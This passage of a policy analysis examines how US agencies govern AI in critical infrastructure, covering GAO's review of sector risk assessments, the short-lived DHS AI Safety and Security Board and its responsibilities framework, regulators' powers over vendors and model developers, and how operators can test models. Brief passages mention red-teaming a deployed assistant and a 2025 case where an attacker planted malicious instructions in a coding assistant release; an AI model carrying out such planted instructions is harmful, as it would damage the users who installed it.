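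Crichton and colleagues also see a clash between the pass-or-fail requirements that infrastructure companies are used to and AI models, which produce a given result only with some probability. They conclude that companies need to focus on reducing the likelihood of harm instead of working through a checklist. They are right about checklists but go a little too far, because a regulator can turn a probability into a pass mark, such as a limit of 1% on missed alarms. Companies can comply with such a limit in the usual way, provided someone has chosen the number and can afford the test.

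Testing may be the harder part, because energy, water and communications companies can take their systems offline only for short periods. Where AI controls physical equipment, participants said, thorough testing may be prohibitively expensive or technically impossible. Small operators face further problems, including few technical staff, hardly any say in the standards others write for them, and old equipment that produces little usable data.

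Workshop participants wanted guidance for their own sectors and thought NIST's profiles were a good way to provide it, but they recognized that profiles take a long time to write. Crichton and colleagues suggest that trusted outside organizations might be faster. The concern about speed was justified, since NIST did not announce its critical infrastructure profile until almost two years after the workshop.

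### The agencies' explanations

The SRMAs told GAO that 90 days was too short. Most of them also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they lacked data on uses and risks in their sectors. CISA officials agreed that there was little historical data and said this might remain a problem. GAO also said the assessments fell short because most agencies had followed incomplete guidance from DHS.

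The grades support GAO's explanation. Between 15 and 17 assessments earned full marks on each activity that CISA's template covered properly, but none did on the three activities it omitted or covered only in part. The agencies seem to have completed the template and done nothing more. However, the missing parts were also the hardest, so agencies without data might have left them blank even on a better template. Lack of time cannot fully explain the gaps either, because one agency estimated likelihoods by the same deadline.

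A shortage of staff may have contributed, as it has to SRMAs' struggles with other duties. In a November 2026 audit of cybersecurity in food and agriculture, GAO found that the two lead agencies, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration, had not fully met five of 16 legal requirements. Both blamed a lack of resources and staff. The audit did not cover the AI assessments, but a better template would do little to help an agency that lacks the staff to complete it.

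DHS and CISA improved their guidance. After two workshops in July 2024, CISA issued a new template in August that required agencies to define specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences and to match mitigations to particular uses of AI. It also let them express risks as percentages or rankings. But it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. According to CISA officials, neither did a framework on roles and responsibilities that DHS issued that November, which covered the size of possible harms but not their likelihood.

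CISA planned to hold another workshop and issue more guidance in November 2024. The workshop was for the sectors that CISA leads, and the agency did not tell GAO whether the other SRMAs would receive the guidance. Energy, water, finance and health all have other lead agencies, so all four could have missed both the workshop and the guidance.

GAO recommended that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the new guidance with every SRMA. DHS agreed and set itself a deadline of March 31, 2025. The second round of assessments was due by the end of January, so guidance delivered on that deadline would have reached the agencies two months too late.

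### The pause

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending its requirement for yearly AI assessments. In March he signed another order calling for a review of national critical infrastructure policies (Friedman, 2025, *Trump issues executive order on risk management with national resilience strategy*).

One of the policies affected was National Security Memorandum 22, which Biden issued in April 2024. It confirmed the 16 sectors and their lead agencies, made CISA the national coordinator, and required DHS to prepare a national plan every two years for managing infrastructure risks. CISA reported in April 2025 that the government had paused work on the memorandum during the review. According to GAO, CISA at that point did not expect final instructions for the agencies until June 2026.

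As of July 2026, GAO's recommendation on the AI assessments was still open. DHS told GAO that nobody could develop new sector risk assessments until the review was complete, and that CISA would then take up the subject with the SRMAs again "as appropriate". The new estimated completion date was March 31, 2027, two years after the original one and more than three years after the first assessments.

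The review may not have had to stop the work. A law that Congress passed in January 2021 requires SRMAs to assess risks to their sectors, and a president cannot suspend it by reviewing a memorandum. An SRMA could arguably study AI under that law without waiting for the review to end. But it would lack CISA's updated guidance, and it might have to start again if the review changed the agencies' roles.

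Trump's March 2025 order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, also provides for the kind of measurement that the AI assessments lacked. It calls for a National Risk Register that "identifies, articulates, and quantifies" natural and malign risks to infrastructure. Officials had 240 days, until mid-November 2025, to coordinate its development. But in March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the policy documents meant to carry out the order were not yet available.

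When the assessments resume, the agencies will need operators to describe how they use AI. In the first round, 17 of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questions said their SRMA had asked for their views on AI risks. DHS abolished its confidentiality framework in 2025 and did not propose a replacement until July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). Failures of operators' AI systems are the best available evidence of how likely each risk is, but operators have good reason not to disclose them until they are sure that what they say will stay confidential.

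## The AI Safety and Security Board and its division of duties

Executive Order 14110, which required the sector assessments, also directed DHS to set up a board of outside advisers on AI in critical infrastructure. DHS announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on April 26, 2024. Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, said AI could improve government services but its "errant use" could have a "tremendously debilitating impact", according to SecurityWeek. The board lasted less than a year and produced one substantial document, which divided the work of making AI safe among the companies and agencies involved. NIST had mostly left that division open, so the document could help an operator find out who should test what.

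### Members and powers

The board had 22 founding members. SecurityWeek's list includes the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Adobe, IBM, Advanced Micro Devices and Amazon's cloud division. DHS also chose civil rights leaders, academics and policymakers, according to its press release in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). Infrastructure companies had fewer seats. Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defense contractor Northrop Grumman each had one, but SecurityWeek named no bank, hospital, electric utility or water utility.

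The founding notice, DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), describes the board's duties as "solely advisory". Members could send the secretary information and recommendations, for example on new risks or on limits to how operators use AI, but they could not inspect a utility or order a developer to hand over test results. The secretary chaired the board without a vote, appointed up to 35 members for two-year terms, and could dismiss them at will.

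DHS exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisers' meetings to be open to the public, because the subject was sensitive. It also appointed every member as a "representative", a type of adviser who speaks for an organization or interest group and is not subject to the conflict-of-interest rules for temporary government employees. Both choices are defensible, but together they let AI companies help write recommendations for themselves in private.

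Critics objected to the number of seats for large technology companies. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* reported complaints that no member represented open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The board also had no social media companies, such as Meta. Mayorkas told FedScoop that social media was "a discrete line of endeavor" outside the board's main concern. Government Technology reported that he had looked for leaders who would together represent "each integral part of the ecosystem".

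The answer about social media is reasonable, but it overlooks that Meta was also a leading developer of downloadable models. These matter to operators because a utility that runs one on its own computers can keep the same version for years and let an outside laboratory examine it without asking the developer. The best-known AI developers on the board, such as OpenAI and Google, mainly sold access to models that ran on the developers' computers, so they had less reason to raise that option. On the other hand, the recommendations would be voluntary, so DHS needed the agreement of the companies that would carry them out.

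### The framework of November 2024

DHS published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* on November 14, 2024. It described the framework as written "by and for" every layer of the AI supply chain (*DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure*, Security Today, 2024). The framework has recommendations for five groups: providers of cloud services and computing power, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society (such as universities, unions and nonprofits), and the public sector. DHS sorted each group's recommendations under security, design, data, deployment and monitoring.

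DHS kept the three categories of vulnerability that CISA had used for the sector assessments. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, DHS and the board then ranked risks on four levels by the scale and severity of the harm. Applied to the alarm assistant, the levels might look like this:

- **Asset-level risk:** the assistant hides a critical alarm at one utility, and a town loses power.
- **Sector risk:** the same fault affects many utilities in one storm.
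- **Systemic and cross-sector risk:** the blackouts also stop water pumps and card payments.
- **Nationally significant risk:** the failure endangers people across the country. This level also includes AI that gives significant help to someone building weapons.

The ranking is useful because it separates local faults from the correlated failures that a test at one utility cannot detect. But a utility cannot work out its own level, because that depends on how many other utilities rely on the same model, which only the vendor or developer is likely to know.

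The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) considered the framework more practical than NIST's because it assigns each recommendation to a particular group. This was an improvement on NIST's "joint responsibility of all AI actors". Developers should build in security from the start, look for dangerous capabilities, test their models and tell customers about the risks. Operators should follow responsible purchasing guidelines, decide where AI is suitable, keep people involved in consequential decisions, train staff, and have a backup in case the AI fails.

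DHS has no separate group for vendors, such as the company that sells the alarm assistant. It defined AI developers as organizations that "develop, train, and/or enable access to AI models or applications". Both the vendor and the company that trained the model inside the assistant would probably fit this definition. If the utility asks which of them tested the assistant's reliability, each could say that the other did.

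### What an operator could enforce

The framework is voluntary, so no operator could enforce its recommendations as law. An operator's best option would be to copy a recommendation into a contract. The table lists the main recommendations on evaluating AI and sharing the results, as the law firms Baker McKenzie, Morrison Foerster and Alston & Bird describe them. The last column shows what a contract would have to add.

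| Group | Recommendation | What a contract would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Identify capabilities that could affect infrastructure, for example in cybersecurity | Whether customers see the findings |
| Developers | Test for biases, failure modes and vulnerabilities | Which failures count, and how many are too many |
| Developers | Test reliability under normal conditions and a wide range of others | Which conditions, such as a storm with 400 alarms |
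| Developers | Support independent assessments of models that present heightened risks | Who decides that a risk is heightened, who pays the assessor, and who reads the report |
| Developers | Enable infrastructure customers to conduct their own risk assessments | Which documents and what access the customer gets |
| Cloud providers | Test their systems | Whether customers see the results |
| Operators | Evaluate uses of AI and their risks | Information about the model from the supplier |
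| Operators | Carry out TEVV periodically and after incidents | Permission to test, and notice of changes to the model |
| Operators | Track and share performance data | Who receives the data, and what they may do with it |

DHS also suggested that civil society groups consider infrastructure when they develop standards for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). An operator could hardly enforce this suggestion, because it has no contract with those groups.

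The recommendation to enable customers' own risk assessments is probably the most valuable to a utility, because it would help with the system-level tests that only the utility can run. But if the utility copied the recommendation into its contract unchanged, the vendor could claim to comply by sending a two-page brochure. A stronger clause might require the vendor to provide a test copy of the assistant and 30 days' written notice before any change of model, and let the utility stop paying if the vendor failed to provide either one. The vendor could safely agree to the notice period only if the developer had promised it at least as much notice.

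The recommendation on independent assessments is weaker than it sounds because "support" could mean anything from paying for a thorough outside test to answering an assessor's emails. A developer that decides whether its own model presents heightened risks can also avoid the recommendation by deciding that it doesn't.

Sharing performance data could reveal problems that no single test would. Biometric Update reported that DHS wanted operators to share results to improve understanding of how models behave in practice. If ten of fifty utilities using an AI assistant reported that it had misread the same alarm code, the other forty could switch it off before the next storm. However, a regulator or a customer's lawyer might use a report of a missed alarm as evidence against the utility that filed it, so most utilities would want legal protection before sharing.

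The framework dealt mainly with who does the work, which is one of the seven matters that someone has to settle before a regulator can enforce a requirement. It left thresholds and evidence largely open. On enforcement, DHS suggested that public agencies use law and regulation to advance AI standards, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Mayorkas wrote in a cover letter that he planned talks with infrastructure companies on how to adapt the framework to each sector. Those talks could have produced the missing details, but the board had little more than two months left.

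### The end of the board

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office and 67 days after the framework's release, acting DHS secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. Huffman cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

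Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, called the decision "brash and shortsighted" in a letter to the new secretary, Kristi Noem. Peters asked Noem to reinstate the members or appoint qualified replacements. According to an attached list, many of the committees were based on acts of Congress, but the AI board was based on Executive Order 14110. Trump had revoked that order the same day Huffman dismissed the members. DHS still had a general legal power to keep advisory boards, but no law required it to keep this one.

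DHS then abolished the board itself and seven other advisory committees in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), filed on March 12 and effective from March 7. The department was carrying out an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy. It explained only that ending the eight committees was in its best interest, and did not discuss what any of them had achieved.

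The board's end is poor evidence about the quality of its advice, because Huffman dismissed the members of every committee at once. A board with much better recommendations would probably have been dismissed too. The division of duties did not get a fair trial either. The SRMAs had complained that 90 days was too short just to describe the risks in their sectors, and companies had even less time to change how they test AI before the board lost its members. A board that depends on a president's order and a secretary's support can disappear overnight, so it is unsuited to checking, year after year, whether developers and operators carry out their duties.

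Mayorkas had predicted that the framework would endure even if the board did not. By November 2024 the board had 23 members, and Mayorkas reported that all of them supported the recommendations and said he expected the members to follow them. There is little evidence that they did, or that any sector adopted the framework. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, described the framework to its members five days after publication in *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024), but this does not show that any of them adopted it. The financial sector's control objectives build on NIST's framework. Some companies may have followed DHS's recommendations without announcing it.

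### CIPAC and its replacement

The same notice abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the framework for confidential talks between agencies and industry. CIPAC arguably mattered more to operators than the AI board did. Under it, companies and trade associations in each sector organized and ran their own sector coordinating councils, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*. Government agencies met in parallel councils.

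CIPAC meetings were exempt from federal transparency rules, and companies could speak in them with less fear of legal consequences. In *Sources*, a January 2026 CyberScoop article, a former DHS official said that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects a company only when it talks to the government one to one. CIPAC also covered conversations with many agencies and companies at once. A utility that wanted to warn 50 others about a faulty AI product would need that broader protection.

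DHS asked operators to share data on how their AI performs, but less than four months later it closed CIPAC, the main forum where they could have done so safely. After the closure, the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government the findings of its cybersecurity working group, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

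DHS established a replacement on July 1, 2026. The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) can have four types of council, as Smart Cities Dive reported:

- sector councils, much like those under CIPAC
- cross-sector councils, for problems that spread from one sector to another
- industry councils, for industries that serve several sectors
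- regional councils, for operators and governments in one area

ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, which DHS can renew any number of times. CISA manages the councils, and its director approves their members, whereas industry used to choose its own representatives. The foundation suggests this could help CISA bring people together faster. It could also make companies less candid, since the government now decides who takes part.

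Accounts differ on how well the new system protects companies. The foundation writes that it preserves CIPAC's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the old liability protections. They may be describing different protections. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the passage in which DHS exempted ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which allows its meetings to be private. That exemption alone does not protect a company from the legal consequences of what it discloses. Security specialists in the health and water sectors, which need to share such information, were worried. Errol Weiss of the health sector's information-sharing center urged the government to address companies' legal exposure. In WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*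 (2026), Jennifer Lyn Walker called the missing protections and the limited terms "concerning".

ANCHOR-CI's stated purposes are to review threats, discuss vulnerabilities, exchange best practices on technical assistance and make recommendations, according to the passage in CyberScoop and a summary of the notice in the Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026). AI testing is not among them, but a council could still take it up, since a model that misreads alarms is a vulnerability. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray names AI as one of the problems that rarely affect a single sector, and notes that technology companies serving many sectors had no natural place in the old system. An industry council could give AI developers a seat without creating the new AI sector that some people have proposed.

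Much depends on how CISA uses the councils. DHS left many procedures to future bylaws, including rules on ethics and record-keeping. *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency's October 2026 plan mentions AI only briefly. CISA does promise guidance on companies' dependence on outside suppliers, and an operator that rents a general-purpose model depends on such a supplier.

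## Legal powers over operators, vendors and model developers

An SRMA can issue little more than guidance, on suppliers or anything else. Of the duties set out in the 2021 law on SRMAs, now in title 6 of the U.S. Code, the closest to rule-making is "recommending security measures". The law gives an SRMA no power to write regulations, inspect companies, demand documents or impose fines.

The law directs each agency to use its "authorities under applicable law". An agency that already regulates its sector under another act can therefore continue to do so, but the phrase gives no agency new powers.

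GAO notes that supplying information for SRMA activities is voluntary, even in sectors where the same agency is also a regulator. Officials from the two agencies that share responsibility for the government facilities sector told GAO that, before the 2021 law, they could not make their partners answer questions for a risk assessment. The law then required every SRMA to assess risks, but it did not require anyone to answer the agencies' questions. This is probably one reason the agencies knew so little about AI in their sectors when they had to assess it.

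The Department of Energy could recommend a simulated storm test to the electric utility with the alarm assistant, help to run it and warn other utilities about the results. It could not order the utility to switch off an assistant that had failed, except in a grid emergency declared by the president. The U.S. Treasury is in a similar position with banks. Its *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (SRMA) says that the department's SRMA function "depends on collaboration and coordination" with several partners, including the financial regulators.

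### Who can bind whom

Sector regulators hold the binding powers, which are strongest over operators, weaker over vendors and weakest over model developers. The table covers only powers specific to each sector. General laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection apply to developers as they do to other companies.

| Sector | Who can bind the operator | Who can reach the vendor | Who can reach the developer |
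|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Federal banking agencies for banks; the National Credit Union Administration for federally insured credit unions | Banking agencies, for services to banks; nobody, for services to credit unions alone | Banking agencies, most clearly if the developer serves a bank directly |
| Energy (electricity) | Federal regulators for the bulk grid; states, cities or cooperative boards for local distribution | Nobody directly | Nobody directly |
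| Health | Health and Human Services and the states | The FDA, if the product is a medical device; privacy officials, if the vendor handles patient data | The same bodies, but only if the developer itself sells a device or handles patient data |
| Water | The EPA and the states | Nobody directly | Nobody directly |

Where the table lists "nobody directly", a regulator can still tell a utility not to buy a product without certain evidence, but the utility then needs enough bargaining power to get that evidence from its supplier.

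### Banks and credit unions

The banking agencies have the broadest powers over vendors. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires another company to do certain kinds of work, the bank's federal supervisor can regulate and examine that work as if the bank did it on its own premises. Congress wrote the act with outside computer centers in mind, which were starting to do banks' bookkeeping, and the services it listed include posting deposits, calculating interest and similar clerical or statistical work. A language model that reviews suspicious transactions may not fit that list, but supervisors have read the act broadly enough to examine cloud computing companies.

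If a bank rents a model directly from its developer, the developer is the bank's service provider, and examiners have a good case for asking how it tests new versions. If the bank gets the model through a vendor, examiners have a strong claim to examine the vendor but a weaker claim to examine the developer, which may have no contract with any bank. In either case, the power covers work done for banks. It might extend to how the developer manages updates, but using it to investigate how the developer trained the model would be a stretch.

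Credit unions do much the same business as small banks, but their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, lacks bank regulators' power to examine vendors. Congress gave it temporary authority over vendors ahead of the year 2000 computer problem and let that authority expire at the end of 2001. The agency can examine a credit union and ask its vendor to cooperate, but the vendor can refuse. If a bank and a credit union bought the same AI product, only the bank's supervisor could insist on examining the company that made it. This matters because credit unions are mostly small and depend heavily on vendors.

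### The electric grid

Binding federal rules for electricity apply to utilities but do not extend beyond them. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, drafts reliability standards for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve. Either body can then enforce them (FERC order, Federal Register, 2026), and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards bind NERC-registered companies that own, operate or use the bulk grid, which consists mainly of large power plants and high-voltage lines.

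Congress left local distribution out of the federal standards. State utility commissions generally oversee the lines that bring power to homes, while city councils and cooperative boards often govern utilities owned by cities or customers. A utility with two control rooms, one of them for local distribution, could therefore install the same alarm assistant in both and have federal standards apply in only one.

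The federal standards don't cover suppliers either. In 2016 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on supply-chain risk, but specified that the standard should not put obligations directly on vendors. FERC can penalize a utility that has no plan for checking its suppliers. If a utility with a plan asks its vendor for the developer's test results and doesn't get them, FERC cannot penalize the vendor or the developer.

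The rules also take a long time to change. Most computer systems on the bulk grid count as "low impact", so they face fewer security requirements. A NERC review recommended stronger protection for them in October 2022. NERC submitted a new standard in December 2024, and FERC's approval took effect in May 2026, more than three and a half years after the review. In January 2026, NERC published a plan for updating its security standards and told FERC that the work would consider AI among other new technologies. At the same pace, a resulting rule on AI would take effect in 2029.

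### Health and intended use

Hospitals answer to several parts of the Department of Health and Human Services. To receive Medicare payments, for example, they must meet federal conditions on staffing, records and quality of care. States also license them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products rather than hospitals, and its power over a product depends on what the product is for. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges that intention largely from labels, advertisements and other statements by the company.

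The same model can therefore fall on either side of the line:

- A developer sells a model for writing and research and makes no medical claims for it. The model is not a device, even if thousands of doctors consult it.
- A vendor uses the model in a product that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The product is a device, and the vendor has to meet the FDA's requirements before selling it.
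- A hospital uses the model to draft discharge summaries. There may be no device at all, because in 2016 Congress excluded administrative software and some tools that support doctors' decisions.

In the second case the FDA can demand evidence from the vendor, which is responsible for the finished product and for checking its suppliers. The developer has no obligations to the FDA just because a customer built a device on its model. Regulating by intended use works less well for a general-purpose model than for a scalpel, which has a narrow purpose. The model's maker can avoid medical regulation by saying little about medicine, even while hospitals become a large part of its business.

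Federal privacy rules require a company that handles identifiable patient records for a hospital to protect them, even if its product is not a medical device, and the department can investigate the company directly. A developer that processes such records can fall under these rules. But the rules deal with who can see, change or lose the records, so they are little help if a model leaves a patient's allergy out of a summary.

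### Water and the EPA's 2023 memorandum

The EPA sets drinking-water standards, and most states enforce them. State officials also inspect each water system every few years. These inspections, called sanitary surveys, cover wells, pumps, treatment equipment and management. In March 2023 the EPA told the states in a memorandum that the surveys had to include the cybersecurity of any operational technology. If an inspector found a serious weakness, the state would have to make the utility fix it.

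The EPA presented this as an interpretation of existing rules and said it therefore did not need to propose a regulation and invite public comment. Inspectors already had to decide whether a system's equipment and operation were adequate to supply safe water, and a pump that an intruder can control from abroad is arguably inadequate.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the memorandum was in effect a new rule. They also pointed out that Congress had dealt with the subject in 2018, when it required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including risks to their computers, and certify to the EPA that they had done so. The memorandum gave the job of assessment to state inspectors and covered smaller systems as well. The court suspended it in July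 2023, and the EPA withdrew it that October, so no court ruled on whether the agency had the power to issue it.

The EPA's reading made engineering sense, but issuing it as a memorandum was risky, and a formal rule might have survived. Adding AI testing to sanitary surveys would face the same objections and would probably be harder to defend in court, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The 2018 law at least mentions computers, but an AI rule would depend on even more steps of interpretation.

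No part of this system covers the companies that sell software to water utilities. Congress can regulate suppliers, and the Safe Drinking Water Act already bans the sale of leaded pipe for drinking water. But Congress has passed no similar law for the software that controls the pumps.

### How one model update could harm four sectors

Because of these limits, some operators, such as local electricity distributors, fall outside their sector's strongest rules, and some vendors escape examination because of who their customers are. The most serious gap for general-purpose models is that, outside finance, a developer that only supplies the underlying model does not have to explain the model's failures to sector regulators.

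Suppose a developer updates a model to make it faster, and the new version skips an important line in one of every 500 long documents. (The figures are invented.) A bank uses the model to review transaction histories, a hospital to draft discharge summaries, an electric utility to rank alarms and a water utility to answer questions about its treatment manual. The bank processes 5,000 documents a week, so it gets about ten errors and may spot the pattern within days. The water utility processes ten a week, so it can expect about one error a year. That error might be a missing step in a chlorine procedure, and staff would have little reason to suspect the update.

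Each regulator starts with the operator, and all three could finish their work without learning why the model skips lines. A state inspector may not visit the water utility for another two years. NERC can ask for the electric utility's records but may find that it followed its supplier plan. The FDA may find that the hospital's software is not a medical device.

The explanation is probably in the developer's test results. They might show that accuracy on long documents fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, which a developer could easily accept in exchange for speed. Nobody in the energy, health or water sector can demand those results. Bank examiners might obtain them, but anything they learn at a company is confidential by default. They could share it with other agencies, though they have no general duty to warn a hospital or a water utility.

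CISA could ask the developer for the results and warn every sector at once, but the developer could refuse. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government has an arrangement for seeing the most advanced models before release, but it is also formally voluntary. A court could order disclosure if someone sued, but most likely long after the developer had replaced the model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) describes a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install on their computers. An attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations, and they failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. Although this was sabotage rather than a faulty model, it shows how many customers a single bad release can reach before anyone intervenes.

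### Designating AI as a sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to create an AI sector with four parts: the models and the software around them, the data centers that run them, the specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. A lead agency would coordinate with the industry, work on security standards and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could with companies.

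CISA has a four-part test for new sectors: the members must perform a common function, their disruption must be debilitating, existing arrangements must be inadequate, and coordination must bring a real benefit. President Biden declined to add space systems or the bioeconomy in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of "many different sectors" and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI passes the test these two failed, because no existing regime matches its risks and threats such as the theft of a trained model have no equivalent elsewhere.

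The argument about distinctive threats is fairly strong. The comparison with space is less convincing, because the nonprofit itself argues that AI is woven into every other sector, which was the reason for refusing to make space a sector. Its definition also includes the fiber lines between AI data centers, which already belong to the communications sector, and the power plants on their sites, which already belong to the energy sector. AI does have one advantage as a sector, which is that only a handful of companies build the leading models, so a lead agency would know which companies to contact.

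Designation alone would mostly provide a point of contact. The new lead agency would work under the same 2021 law as the others and could recommend security measures to developers but not require them. Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to recognize this, because it also asks Congress to let the government set security baselines and suggests a CISA task force to audit data centers and develop enforceable standards. Enforceable standards would change developers' legal position much more than designation would.

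The proposal would also do little about the faulty update, because it is mainly meant to protect AI companies from attackers, not to protect the water utility from an AI company's mistake. Designation would bring developers under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, but that law concerns interference with computer systems "without lawful authority", so it probably would not cover a developer's own bad update. The main benefit would be informal, since a developer that met regularly with the other sectors might warn them sooner.

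The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a narrower proposal. It focuses on data centers, which also lack a designation, and finds that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. It recommends a single federal framework, partly to remove obstacles to building more data centers.

Former officials doubt that a new sector would be easy to create or run. Jessica Maksimov, a coauthor of *The Invisible Backbone*, told Johnson that CISA should lead because it already coordinates across departments and manages eight sectors. Matt Hayden, who expected agencies to fight over the role, said they all have to accept the choice of a lead, and that this had made the attempt to designate space as a sector very difficult. CISA would have rivals, since the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have both been prominent in the Trump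 administration's AI policy. Hayden also noted that under the ANCHOR-CI council system, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors. That could bring developers into the discussions much faster than creating a new sector, with about the same legal effect.

Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive a designation eventually. But he warned against adding a sector and telling it to work like the others, because the 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors are "all over the place" in how they work. Three years earlier, *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (Brooks, Fixler and Montgomery, 2023) criticized the uneven performance of the sector risk management agencies (SRMAs).

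### The Carnegie paper's case for acting now

Kolasky also coauthored the Carnegie Endowment paper of December 3, 2026. In it, Pendleton and colleagues start from the services that depend on AI and ask how to keep them running when AI fails. They draw on a year of research and on experience with bringing earlier digital technologies into critical systems. In January 2024 they examined the risks of relying on a few very large cloud companies, and they think several major outages since then have confirmed those risks. They think AI adds to the problem because it will gradually replace staff, leaving fewer people able to step in when something breaks.

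They argue for urgency mainly on economic grounds. Investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and they think this momentum can carry the cost of making systems more resilient now. Their warning that delay will raise the cost is plausible for contracts and backup systems. An electric utility can negotiate notice of model updates fairly cheaply before it signs a contract, but will find it much harder once its staff depend on the product. The warning applies less clearly to test thresholds, which regulators might set better after a few years of experience.

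Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to every branch of federal and state government, and to businesses and nongovernmental bodies. That suits a system in which no single body has power over the whole chain, but each can wait for another to move first, as the developer and the vendor could under the DHS framework of 2024. Pendleton and colleagues also acknowledge America's "antiregulation reflexes", although they note that prominent AI companies have recently suggested that more oversight may be necessary.

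### The case for voluntary guidance

Supporters of voluntary guidance can point to the grid and water sectors. The rule for low-impact grid systems took more than three years, during which AI models changed greatly, while an agency can revise guidance in months. The EPA's attempt to bind water utilities left nothing in force, which was worse than issuing advice that some utilities might have followed. Companies may also speak more openly to an agency that cannot punish them, and guidance can address vendors and developers that no sector rule covers.

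Nobody knows how well voluntary guidance works. In February 2018 GAO recommended that six departments, including the Treasury, Energy, and Health and Human Services, develop ways to determine whether cybersecurity efforts in their sectors were effective. Almost five years later, none had fully done so. For over two decades, GAO has reported on the problems of relying on voluntary participation. Companies that follow advice without being told to are likely to be the better-run ones, so even a high adoption rate might be weak evidence about the operators at greatest risk.

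The case for voluntary guidance is strongest on how to test AI, because regulators who do not yet know the right limit on missed alarms could easily write a bad one into law. The case is much weaker on access to the results of tests that a developer has already run. Congress could require developers to notify business customers before changing a model, and to give sector regulators the relevant test results after a serious failure. The European Union's AI Act already makes developers of general-purpose models supply some documentation to the companies that build on them. Such a law would need no accuracy threshold and would not go out of date with each new model. Developers would object that the results contain trade secrets, but bank examiners have handled confidential information from service providers for decades. Defining a serious failure would be harder, since the water utility's single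 missing step might not look serious until someone compared it with the bank's ten errors a week.

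## Testing a model that belongs to someone else

Without such a law, operators and most agencies have to judge a model from whatever the developer and the vendor let them see. Their access ranges from a report on the developer's website to a complete copy of the model.

### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What the operator can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published system card | How the model did in the developer's own tests | How it does on the operator's task, and which results the developer left out |
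| Queries through an interface | How the current version answers the operator's own cases | What happens between question and answer, and whether it will work the same way next month |
| Vendor's private evidence | How the finished product did in tests and where it has failed | What the vendor chose not to show, or never learned from the developer |
| Downloadable weights | How one fixed copy behaves, tested as often as the operator likes | What the model learned from, and hidden faults that no test triggers |

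A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. Developers write these cards for all readers, so the cards focus on general ability and catastrophic misuse, such as help with building weapons. The electric utility with the alarm assistant could use a card to rule out a model that often invents facts, but would find nothing in it about alarm codes.

The utility can learn more by querying the model. For example, it can give the model details of last winter's storm and compare the answers with what its engineers now know went wrong. But the developer may have added hidden instructions or filters, and can change them without telling anyone. Many developers' terms also forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so the utility should get written permission before it pays someone to attack the assistant. It could also use a public facility such as the Department of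 Energy's Mjölnir testbed, which lets users compare how well models resist attacks.

The vendor's private evidence is often the only evidence about the finished product. The utility should first ask for the failures the vendor found in testing, because a vendor that can't produce any has probably not tested much.

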